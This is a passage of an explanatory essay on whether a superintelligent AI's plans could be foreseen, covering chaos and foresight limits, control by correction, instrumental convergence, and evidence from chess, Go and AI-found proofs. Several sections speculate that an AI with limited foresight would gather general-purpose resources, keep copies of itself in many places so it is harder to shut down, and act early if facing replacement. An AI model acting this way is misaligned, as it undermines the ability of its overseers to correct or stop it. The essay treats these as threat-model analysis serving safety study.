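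An AI chief executive could still win without deep strategy, by making thousands of sensible small decisions in the time a human needs to approve one. Chess offers some support for this. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of humans and engines used to beat engines playing alone, and that tournaments for such teams seem to have died out, presumably because the humans no longer contributed anything. A human chief executive who always takes the AI's advice is no better than the AI, and one who sometimes overrules it may be worse.

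A reader's comment on the essay raised the separate problem that an AI needs only one field in which a deep strategy gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no such field exists. Their argument gives reason to think such strategies are less likely in general, but it cannot rule out every case.

### The Swedish test scores

As evidence that long-term work depends less on intelligence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues:

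| Occupation | Test score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
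| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The leaders score lower than the professionals, though they earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. They concede that companies might do better with smarter chief executives, but doubt that companies would pay so much and still choose badly.

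Parts of the table do not fit Barak and Edelman's argument. They count a decision as long-term if it involves many people or reaches far into the future. Their argument therefore implies that the heads of the largest companies should depend least on intelligence, but these executives score almost half a standard deviation higher than the heads of the smallest companies and nearly as high as the lawyers. Doctors might also score higher than mayors even if both jobs rewarded intelligence equally, because universities select future doctors largely by their academic results and voters do not select mayors that way.

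AI Impacts offers another explanation. If companies want a chief executive to be charismatic as well as intelligent, and few candidates are exceptional in both respects, they will often appoint someone who isn't the most intelligent. An AI might not have to trade one quality for the other. Most importantly, every group in the table averages within about one standard deviation of the next, so comparing these groups provides little evidence about a planner far outside the human range.

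AI Impacts also corrects the theory behind the data, in which Barak and Edelman suggest that planners need less skill to do as well as possible at long range because only a rule of thumb remains. Finding the right rule and knowing when to apply it can be very hard. Someone who wants to know what weather to expect next July needs decades of careful records and a sound way of averaging them. The marginal benefit of intelligence, meaning how much each further increase improves the results, falls at longer range, but the skill needed to reach the best possible result does not have to fall with it.

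According to the page, an AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but probably not small enough for humans with narrow AI tools to compete. Many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still helps a little where there is chaos. A small advantage can be enough when a planner makes many decisions. Suppose each decision is close to a coin toss, and the better planner has a 55 percent chance of getting it right. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of getting more than half right is about 82 percent. Over 1,000, it is above 99.9 percent. A casino makes money from a small advantage on each of many bets, even though it can't predict any single spin of the roulette wheel.

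### What has changed in AI training since 2022

Some of Barak and Edelman's argument depended on how developers trained AI in 2022. Leading language models such as GPT-3 learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human-written text. Barak and Edelman expected powerful AIs to keep learning from short-term objectives like this one, and argued that such training gives a system no general reason to develop long-term goals.

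They illustrated the point with a model that writes only "blah". The first few repetitions would be very unlikely and score badly, but after about ten of them the next "blah" would be easy to predict and score well. A model that optimized for the highest total score over a long text might therefore write this way despite a few bad scores at the start. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that it had not written.

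That description no longer fits the leading systems. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Since then, developers have used it to train language models that reason through a problem before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and agents that carry out long software tasks. The reward can come after hundreds of steps and depend on all of them. A model can therefore gain by accepting an early loss, which GPT-3's training gave it no reason to do.

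Barak and Edelman had a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to struggle with long tasks. If each step carries a 10 percent risk of a fatal mistake, a system completes a 50-step task only about once in 200 attempts, and it learns little from the failures. If the risk is 1 percent, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. A model that has learned from a huge amount of human writing starts out making fewer fatal mistakes, which probably explains much of why reinforcement learning now works on tasks that looked hopeless in 2022.

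The limit described in the essay still exists, but it now applies to longer plans. A developer can reset a programming task and let a model attempt it thousands of times, using a test to determine the reward, but nobody can do the same with running a company for ten years. An AI may still learn to plan over years by applying what it has learned from shorter tasks, but it would have had little direct practice.

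### Whether humans are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use limits on prediction as part of a broader argument about AI's future. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They expect that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and they conclude that controlling it is a much more tractable problem than others fear.

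Part of their reasoning concerns what they call "irreducible error". Some events are partly random, so even the best forecaster will often be wrong. They argue that people in many fields already perform almost as well as this randomness permits, and that chess is one of relatively few tasks in which human limitations leave a machine so much room to improve. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

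Heninger's calculation shows that a foresight horizon exists, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about irreducible error concerns how close people are to it. Sotala had made this distinction eight years earlier, replying to Anderson and Lawrence that limits to prediction do not imply that humans are close to them.

Poor human performance is weak evidence that people have reached a limit on foresight. Sotala cites a 1992 survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers among those who perform badly. Weather is the standard example of chaos, so chaos alone cannot explain the list. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to feedback. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. A parole officer may wait years to find out, and never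 learns how the prisoners who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Better records and more careful use of them might improve such judgements a great deal.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, gives cases in which people had stopped improving well short of what was possible. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40 percent before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that people had failed for years to prove. Neither task involves forecasting a chaotic system, so these cases do not refute the prediction about elections. But anyone who had taken the human record in either field as a natural limit would have been wrong.

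The same reply argues that one of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims is true by definition. If AI is always compared with a person who has AI help, every improvement in AI also helps the person, so AI can never pull ahead. The reply is right about the definition, but the person could still do worse than the AI if following its advice were slower or worse than letting it act.

The reply's claim that AI is already falsifying both predictions is premature. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about the people it was debating, usually persuaded them better than a human opponent did. Winning a debate doesn't show that AI can get people to harm their own interests. On forecasting, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged in the summer of 2026 that the best AI systems and the best humans were too close to tell apart. Narayanan and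 Kapoor's view allows AI to match the best people, but it would be wrong if AI then went far ahead of them.

Critics also object that this argument proves too much. People face the same chaos, yet they build dams, eradicate diseases and land spacecraft on Mars, so chaos does not rule out successful planning. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence in particular, one has to add the premise that people can already predict nearly everything that can be predicted.

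Barak and Edelman's own historical example is evidence against that addition. They observe that the scientific revolution led to 10,000-fold growth in economic output, though human brains had not improved since hunter-gatherer times. They conclude that individual intelligence was not what held humanity back. It also follows that hunter-gatherers, who lived in the same chaotic world, were far from the limit of what planning could achieve.

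Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the next few decades, and they do not claim to know what lies much further ahead. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their argument even for the next few decades, and rejects the claim that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible.

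### Control without long-range prediction

In Heninger's calculation, the player launches the ball and then does nothing. Suppose the player could instead measure the ball's path after every bounce and nudge it back to within 0.1 millimetres of the intended one. The error would grow to about 0.5 millimetres by the next disk, or somewhat more after a glancing hit, and the player would then reduce it to 0.1 again. Because the error would not build up from bounce to bounce, a player with ordinary instruments could keep going long after a perfect launch would have failed.

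The ball's sensitivity to small differences makes it hard to predict but also easy to steer, because a tiny push has a large effect two or three bounces later. Engineers use rapid corrections of this kind to balance a rocket on its exhaust and to hold hot plasma in place inside an experimental fusion reactor. They do not need to predict what the plasma would do if left alone for a minute.

In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader objected that no agent can control anything beyond its ability to predict. Another replied that machines could influence many outcomes more subtly than people can. The pinball example largely resolves this disagreement, because the player has to predict the ball's path only as far as the next chance to correct it. A player who can correct the ball after every bounce can control it for 1,000 bounces by predicting one bounce at a time.

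A planner can also avoid what it cannot predict. Heninger reports that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a chosen ramp, which scores points and returns it to the flipper. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. Heninger concludes that an unpredictable system limits skill. That is true for players who have to let the ball bounce among the disks, but the 12-bounce limit does not cap the score of a player who rarely lets that happen.

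These replies weaken the argument from chaos considerably, but control requires the planner to observe the system often, act before the error grows too large and have enough power to correct it. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew. An AI that steered a country's politics would similarly have to keep intervening for months or years. Each intervention would give people a chance to notice it, unlike a single perfectly calculated push at the start.

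This affects how far the comparison with Stockfish applies to the real world. Someone can be confident that a much better planner will succeed where it can watch events closely and correct its mistakes, but not where it gets one attempt and then has to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast therefore depends on what access an AI would have as well as how intelligent it would be.

### What a planner with limited foresight would prefer

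If these limits hold, they make a superintelligence's distant moves harder to predict than the capability gap alone would. A planner that expects surprises will keep revising its plans, much as Stockfish searches again after each of its opponent's moves. The AI may therefore not know what it will be doing in three years. In that case, people could not find out by examining its internal workings or by asking it, even if they had good reason to believe its answers.

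A superintelligence's general preferences may be easier to predict. None of the writers who argue from chaos works out how it would adapt to its own lack of foresight, but one can infer some of the answer from their premises.

Such an AI would have reason to keep its options open. Suppose it can spend all its money today on a specialised factory that will be worth 100 under one set of conditions and nothing under another. Or it can wait to see which conditions arise and then build a smaller factory suited to them, worth 70 either way. If it thinks the two sets equally likely, building today is worth 50 on average, so it should wait. It should build today only if it is more than 70 percent sure that the first set will arise. A planner with less foresight will be that confident less often, so it will more often prefer money, computing power and other resources with many uses.

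An AI with limited foresight would also have reason to spread its assets. One that could foresee every fire, power failure and police raid could keep everything in the safest building, but one that gives each building a 10 percent chance of being lost would do better to keep copies in three. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent.

Lack of foresight can also favour bargaining. An AI that was certain of winning a conflict without losses would gain little from a compromise. But suppose it gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning and expects the fighting to destroy a quarter of everything at stake. Fighting would then give it 60 percent of the original total on average, so it should prefer an agreement that gives it 65 percent if it expects the other side to keep its word.

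An observer could foresee these preferences without knowing what the AI would eventually do with its resources. The preferences may not be reassuring, though, because an AI that holds general-purpose resources and keeps copies of itself in many places is harder to shut down, whatever it wants.

The inference also has exceptions, because it assumes that the AI can wait without losing much and that it cares about average results or dislikes risk. An AI that valued only complete success might reject a 65 percent share and fight for the whole. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would lose its options by waiting, so it might act at once on a plan it knew would probably fail.

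## The view that shared constraints make strategies recognisable

An AI that kept its options open and stored copies of itself in several buildings would be responding to features of the world that people also know. Some people extend this reasoning to almost everything a superintelligence would do. They argue that it would face the same physical laws, costs and bottlenecks as human planners, so its designs and plans would be of familiar kinds, though it might carry them out far better.

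### Physical limits

Energy is the clearest example of a shared constraint. Anything that acts on a large scale needs a lot of it, and no intelligence can create it from nothing. A superintelligence would have to collect energy from the sun (directly, or through wind, rivers, plants and fossil fuels), from heat underground, from the tides or from atomic nuclei. It would then have to move that energy to its machines through wires, in fuel or as light. If large power stations were still cheaper to run than many small ones, it would want a network in which a few thick lines branch into many thin ones, like today's electricity grids, pipelines and roads.

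Physics also limits how much better its equipment could be. A heat engine, such as a gas turbine, turns part of the heat that flows from a hot place to a cold one into useful work. The largest share it can turn into work is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

Both temperatures are measured in kelvin, from absolute zero. If gas burns at 1,800 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300, the limit is 1 − 300/1,800, or about 83 percent. The best gas-fired power stations already achieve a little over 60 percent. Even a perfect engineer using an engine that works between those temperatures could get only about a third more electricity from the same gas.

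People who hold this view expect an AI's strategies to be recognisable in manufacturing too. An AI that had to make paperclips more cheaply would probably choose a cheap metal, buy good machines, put a large factory near its power and raw materials, and keep stock in warehouses along the delivery routes. A management consultant would give similar advice, but the AI would be better at working out the details. An AI designing a fusion power station would start from the known ways of confining plasma, and it would still need to run experiments because its simulations would be imperfect.

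However, a physical limit applies only to the kind of device it describes. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824. By the early 1840s William Grove had built a fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen without burning them, so Carnot's limit does not apply to it. An engineer in 1824 could have been right about the best possible steam engine without foreseeing the fuel cell. People can also fail to foresee an invention because it relies on laws nobody has discovered yet, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example.

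The argument is therefore most convincing where people know the relevant laws and have already tried many of the options, as they have with energy. It is much weaker for persuasion or for designing living things, where nobody has a formula like Carnot's for calculating how much improvement is still possible.

### Means that suit many goals

Instrumental convergence provides a second reason to expect familiar strategies, and it applies even when people do not know an AI's goal. Suppose one AI's goal is to prove theorems, another's is to eradicate malaria, and a third's is to cover the Sahara with statues. More computing power, electricity and money would help all three, and none of them can finish if its operators switch it off first. An observer who doesn't know which AI has which goal can still expect each of them to seek these resources and to have some reason to avoid being shut down.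 The expectation is weaker for modest goals, because an AI that only had to finish one short calculation would gain nothing from large amounts of extra resources.

Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine whose purpose is unknown. A person who saw metal pipes inside it could guess that the builders chose a hard material so that the pipes would keep their shape. Superconducting cables, which carry current without resistance, would suggest that the machine moves electrical power efficiently. The person could conclude that the machine serves some goal without knowing which, and Arbital notes that people may be more certain of an agent's means than of its ends. Someone playing Deep Blue is in the opposite position, because they know its goal but not its moves.

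How much an observer recognises still depends on what they know. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911. An engineer who opened the same machine in 1890 would have recognised the pipes and might have guessed that the cables carried current, but would not have understood why the cables were kept so cold.

Even a well-informed observer can use instrumental convergence to predict little more than the kinds of means an AI would seek. An AI that wants more computing power could rent it, steal it, persuade a government to build it, or rewrite its own software to need less. The thesis does not predict which of these it would choose, or when and where it would act. It does suggest what to watch, such as large purchases of chips and electricity.

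A prediction that holds for almost every goal also has a drawback, because seeing it come true reveals almost nothing about the AI's goal. Suppose that one AI in ten is dangerous, and that 90 percent of dangerous AIs and 90 percent of harmless ones would try to get more computing power. If an AI does so, the chance that it is dangerous is still one in ten. To tell the two groups apart, an observer needs behaviour that is more common in one of them. If half of the dangerous AIs but only 5 percent of the harmless ones would hide their purchases, catching an AI hiding them raises the chance that it is dangerous to about 53 percent.

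### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Chess can test whether a superhuman planner arrives at ideas that people recognise. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. If the game itself leads strong players to certain ideas, AlphaZero should have found many of the ideas that people did.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network, which processes a position in 20 main layers that each produce 16,384 numbers. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, defined a concept as any rule that assigns a value to a position. For example, "has both bishops" has a value of 1 or 0, while "mobility", roughly how freely the pieces can move, can take a range of values. The researchers took concepts from the hand-written evaluation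 formula in an old version of Stockfish and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins.

They then drew positions from 100,000 human games and tried to predict the value of each concept from the numbers in a single layer, using a weighted sum:

predicted value = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

The *z*s are the layer's numbers, and the *w*s and *b* are constants chosen to fit up to 100,000 positions. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The researchers penalised large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and measured accuracy on positions they had held back. They kept the formula simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept from the arrangement of the pieces. As a further safeguard, they ran the same procedure on the raw board position and on random values unrelated to chess.

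Many human chess concepts were easier to predict from the layers of AlphaZero's network than from the raw board, which indicates that the network had computed something closely related to them. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later. When the researchers trained the program again from scratch, the concepts developed in a very similar way. One would expect this if chess favours certain ideas, although two runs of the same program are hardly independent evidence.

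The match with human concepts was incomplete, and AlphaZero's development did not follow the history of human play. McGrath and colleagues also caution that they measured only correlation, so they cannot say whether the network uses a concept when it chooses a move. They looked mostly for concepts that people already had, so finding many of them is little evidence of how much else the network had learned.

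### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that go with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI player without it benefited from learning it, and only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. For each remaining pattern, they selected positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it and used these as puzzles.

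Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

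| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop to the same square by a detour, first using it to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. Provoking a weakness in this way is an old idea, but the reason for it was new. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster saw the point of the detour after reading AlphaZero's analysis, and went from none out of four on this concept to two out of four.

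One grandmaster failed to learn another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected the right pawn advance in a later one because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that strong players rely on principles that AlphaZero never learned to prioritise, such as getting the king to safety early.

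This is encouraging but weak evidence that people can learn a superhuman planner's ideas. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study had no control group, so the second set of puzzles may simply have been easier. However, the scoring may have been too strict, since the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

The scores before teaching matter more for the question of anticipation. Some of the world's best players found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time, even though they could see the whole board and knew the goal. The figure would be higher in ordinary positions, because the researchers had picked these for their unfamiliar ideas. But a strategy that defeats people is likely to depend on unfamiliar positions. The grandmasters also had help that people facing a hostile AI might lack, because researchers had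 searched AlphaZero's network for its ideas and printed out its calculations.

### What Go professionals learned from AI

Chess may be too constrained to show how original a superintelligence could be. People have studied it for centuries, and it may leave little room for radically new strategies. If unfamiliar strategies become more common from noughts and crosses to chess to richer domains, then AlphaZero's resemblance to human players is weak evidence of what an AI would do in the world at large.

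Go has a larger board and more possible moves than chess. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in one game astonished Lee and the commentators. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how human play changed afterwards. They analysed 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's preferred move.

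The quality of the professionals' moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before AlphaGo, a move that took a game into a sequence nobody had played scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

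Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues checked situations in which memory would help little. The improvement remained after they removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40 percent of the professionals' moves. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games have entered a new sequence by move 21. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line. Other causes remain possible because the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but nothing else in the period coincided with a comparable change.

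These results support the view that people can learn a superhuman planner's ideas in a game more complex than chess. But they weaken the claim that its strategies would be familiar beforehand. Professionals who had spent their working lives on Go had overlooked better moves that they could play once programs showed them.

### A proof that few people had expected

Mathematics is less constrained than either game, because a proof can use any concept that its author can define. A proof can also be checked whether or not anyone foresaw its method.

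The textbook method for multiplying two square grids of numbers, or matrices, with *n* rows and *n* columns uses *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be divided into quarters repeatedly, with the same saving each time, which reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later work brought it down to about 2.37. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers.

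Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. As late as May 2026, *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* described this as a common conjecture. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine in *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) that he wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful". Strassen himself did not believe that anyone could reach 2, so some experts correctly expected a higher value.

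In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers. In November a second proof showed that it cannot be lower. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means about 32 times as many steps as an exponent of 2. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by 2.25 itself than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

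Parts of the October proof were familiar. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's mathematical results, traces the proof's ingredients to existing techniques, including one that Umans helped develop. People also built on the proof within weeks. The original showed that fast methods exist but did not give one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and showed that no combination of the ingredients it used could bring the exponent below 9/4.

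An earlier result by an OpenAI model followed a similar pattern. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best way to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The model found a better arrangement using algebraic number theory. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the tools had been standard for decades, but the mathematicians involved had considered it far-fetched to apply them to this problem. One of them, Thomas Bloom, said that a person would have needed to work seriously on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, think of translating the construction into number theory and know a specialised branch of that subject.

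Both cases suggest a problem with the claim that a superintelligence's plans would be of known kinds. A person who knows 100 techniques can choose three of them in 161,700 ways, and must also decide how to apply them. Someone who recognises every component of a plan could still have had almost no chance of predicting the combination.

The November proof was harder to recognise even afterwards. It shows that if the exponent were below 9/4, one could compress many circuits for finding repeated items in lists into a single circuit that is impossibly small. The proof-checking language Lean confirmed the result about matrices, so people could be sure it was true before they understood why. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, could not yet explain exactly how the method works and called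 it a completely new framework.

This supports Barak and Edelman's point that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but proofs are unusually easy to check. People can take as long as they need to study a theorem, whereas a strategy directed against them may succeed before they understand it. There is also no equivalent of Lean that could confirm that a plan for a company or a country is safe.

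People can check a proof and still miss something important that follows from it. The November paper also implied that circuits for finding repeats must grow faster than the lists they check, a kind of result researchers had sought since the early 1970s. Nobody had asked the model for it. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University were among the outsiders who spotted it in the paper's summary, and Zamir thought it might matter more than the theorem about matrices. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI's plan could confirm that it would achieve its stated purpose but miss its most important consequence.

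## Whether chess engines win by calculation or by recognition

What chess can teach us about a superintelligence depends partly on how chess programs win. A player can choose a move by calculation, working through sequences of moves and replies, or by recognition, judging the position from learned patterns. A machine that wins by calculating faster should lose much of its advantage where the possibilities multiply too quickly to search. Better recognition might help in politics or war as well as in chess, even though nobody can list the possible moves there.

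If every step allows *b* options, looking *n* steps ahead means examining *b*ⁿ sequences. A planner that can examine *S* times as many sequences as its opponent therefore sees further by only:

extra steps = log *S* / log *b*

Suppose one planner is a million times faster than another. With 30 options per step, as in chess, it can search about four steps further ahead. With 1,000 options it can search two steps further, and with a million options only one. Ideal pruning would roughly double these figures, but the speed advantage would still add fewer steps as the number of options grew.

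### How chess masters choose their moves

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess players positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, his players included six grandmasters, four candidate masters and five much weaker club players. The grandmasters mentioned about as many moves as the others and searched only slightly deeper, although de Groot had at first assumed that they plan longer sequences of moves. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* reports that the grandmasters chose better moves and found them sooner, but that critics have objected to the study's small sample and statistics.

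De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. In tests of this kind, masters did nearly as well as grandmasters. Players one class below master replaced about 72 percent of the pieces correctly, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third. When researchers put the same pieces on random squares, players at every level recalled only three or four, which suggests that the masters' advantage did not come from an exceptional general memory.

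To find out what the masters were remembering, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, asked three players, from novice to master, to copy a position in plain view and rebuild another after seeing it for five seconds. The players' glances at the board and pauses between pieces indicated where one remembered group ended and the next began. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks, and the master's were larger. They proposed that some chunks bring likely good moves to mind, so a master can choose well with only moderate search. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, though other psychologists have disputed it.

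One master is very little evidence, and this one was out of practice. Later experiments confirmed that stronger players use larger groups, but also found that strong players keep a small advantage with random positions.

Human recognition can also be narrow. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes an experiment in which players who specialised in certain openings solved problems from those openings much better than problems from openings they did not play. The difference was about one standard deviation in skill, enough to reduce a grandmaster to the level of a master. If recognition weakens this much within one game, an engine's ability to recognise chess patterns is unlikely to help it in diplomacy. Learning new patterns quickly would be more useful there. DeepMind used the same learning method to train AlphaZero for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but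 it had to train a separate network for each.

### Recognition and simulation outside chess

Sotala applies this research to AI by drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of how experts such as firefighters make decisions. In Klein's model, called recognition-primed decision-making, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, such as a garage fire, and then knows which goals make sense, what to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond. Novices, by contrast, tend to compare options carefully, but they often choose badly because they don't know what is relevant.

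Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than a small kitchen fire would make it. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a basement fire he had not known about. At first he could not explain his order and attributed it to extrasensory perception.

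When experts do not recognise a situation, they may have to simulate it, imagining how it arose and what each action would do. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Sotala treats recognition and simulation as the two main parts of expertise and argues that AI could improve on humans at both. A computer can keep thousands of variables in a simulation, but it still has to learn which ones matter and how they behave.

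Sotala also uses evidence from forecasting tournaments to argue that predicting further ahead does not always require exponentially more calculation. The best forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors, but they may have chosen better ones. This weakens the inference from the formula above, because a planner who can ignore most options has a much smaller *b*.

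But recognition can be learned only where there are regularities. Sotala cites Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who agreed that trustworthy intuition requires both good feedback and a stable relationship between observable signs and outcomes. They thought warfare has such regularities despite its uncertainty, while long-term political forecasting has almost none. An AI with excellent recognition might therefore be very good at choosing a military tactic but much worse at predicting the political order after the war.

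### From Deep Blue to Stockfish's neural network

Chess programs were playing at expert level by the late 1970s. In comments on AI forums, a chess player who writes as GoteNoSente recalls that in the 1990s many strong players still doubted that better calculation would be enough to beat the world champion. They expected programs to get even better at short tactics but keep losing for lack of strategic judgement. Deep Blue proved them wrong in 1997. It searched as many as 200 million positions per second and evaluated them with a hand-designed formula.

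AlphaZero relied much more on recognition. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. The policy directs the search towards promising moves, and the value lets the program evaluate a position without playing it out. In the match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

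| Program | Positions per second | How it judged a position |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | up to 200 million | hand-designed formula |
| Stockfish, 2018 match | about 60 million | hand-written formula |
| AlphaZero, 2018 match | about 60,000 | large neural network |
| Stockfish 18 | over 500 million on the best hardware | small neural network |

AlphaZero's score of 57.45 percent corresponds to an Elo lead of only about 52 points. Counting positions also exaggerates the difference in computation, because AlphaZero's large network did far more arithmetic per position and ran on specialised chips. Still, better judgement made up for a thousandfold difference in the number of positions searched.

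Stockfish gained a neural network in 2020. The network took longer to compute than the old formula, so Stockfish searched fewer positions per second on the same computer, but it played better. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. It would therefore be hard to credit the strongest engine's success to calculation or recognition alone.

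### Chess without search

Researchers can measure what search adds by switching it off. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and with Leela, the open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. In one version, the program simply plays the move that its policy rates highest. In another, it applies its value estimate to each position it can reach in one move and picks the best. With search, it explores 400 simulated continuations before it moves. The tournament ratings were:

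| Engine | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added more than 400 rating points to even the better version without it, enough for an expected score of over 0.9 against that version. But Leela without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search. Here, better recognition raised playing strength nearly as much as 400 simulated continuations did. The comparison is only rough, because the engines also differed in other ways.

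The study mainly aimed to train a new network to play without search. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move. This produced about 15 billion examples and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Hardly any of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

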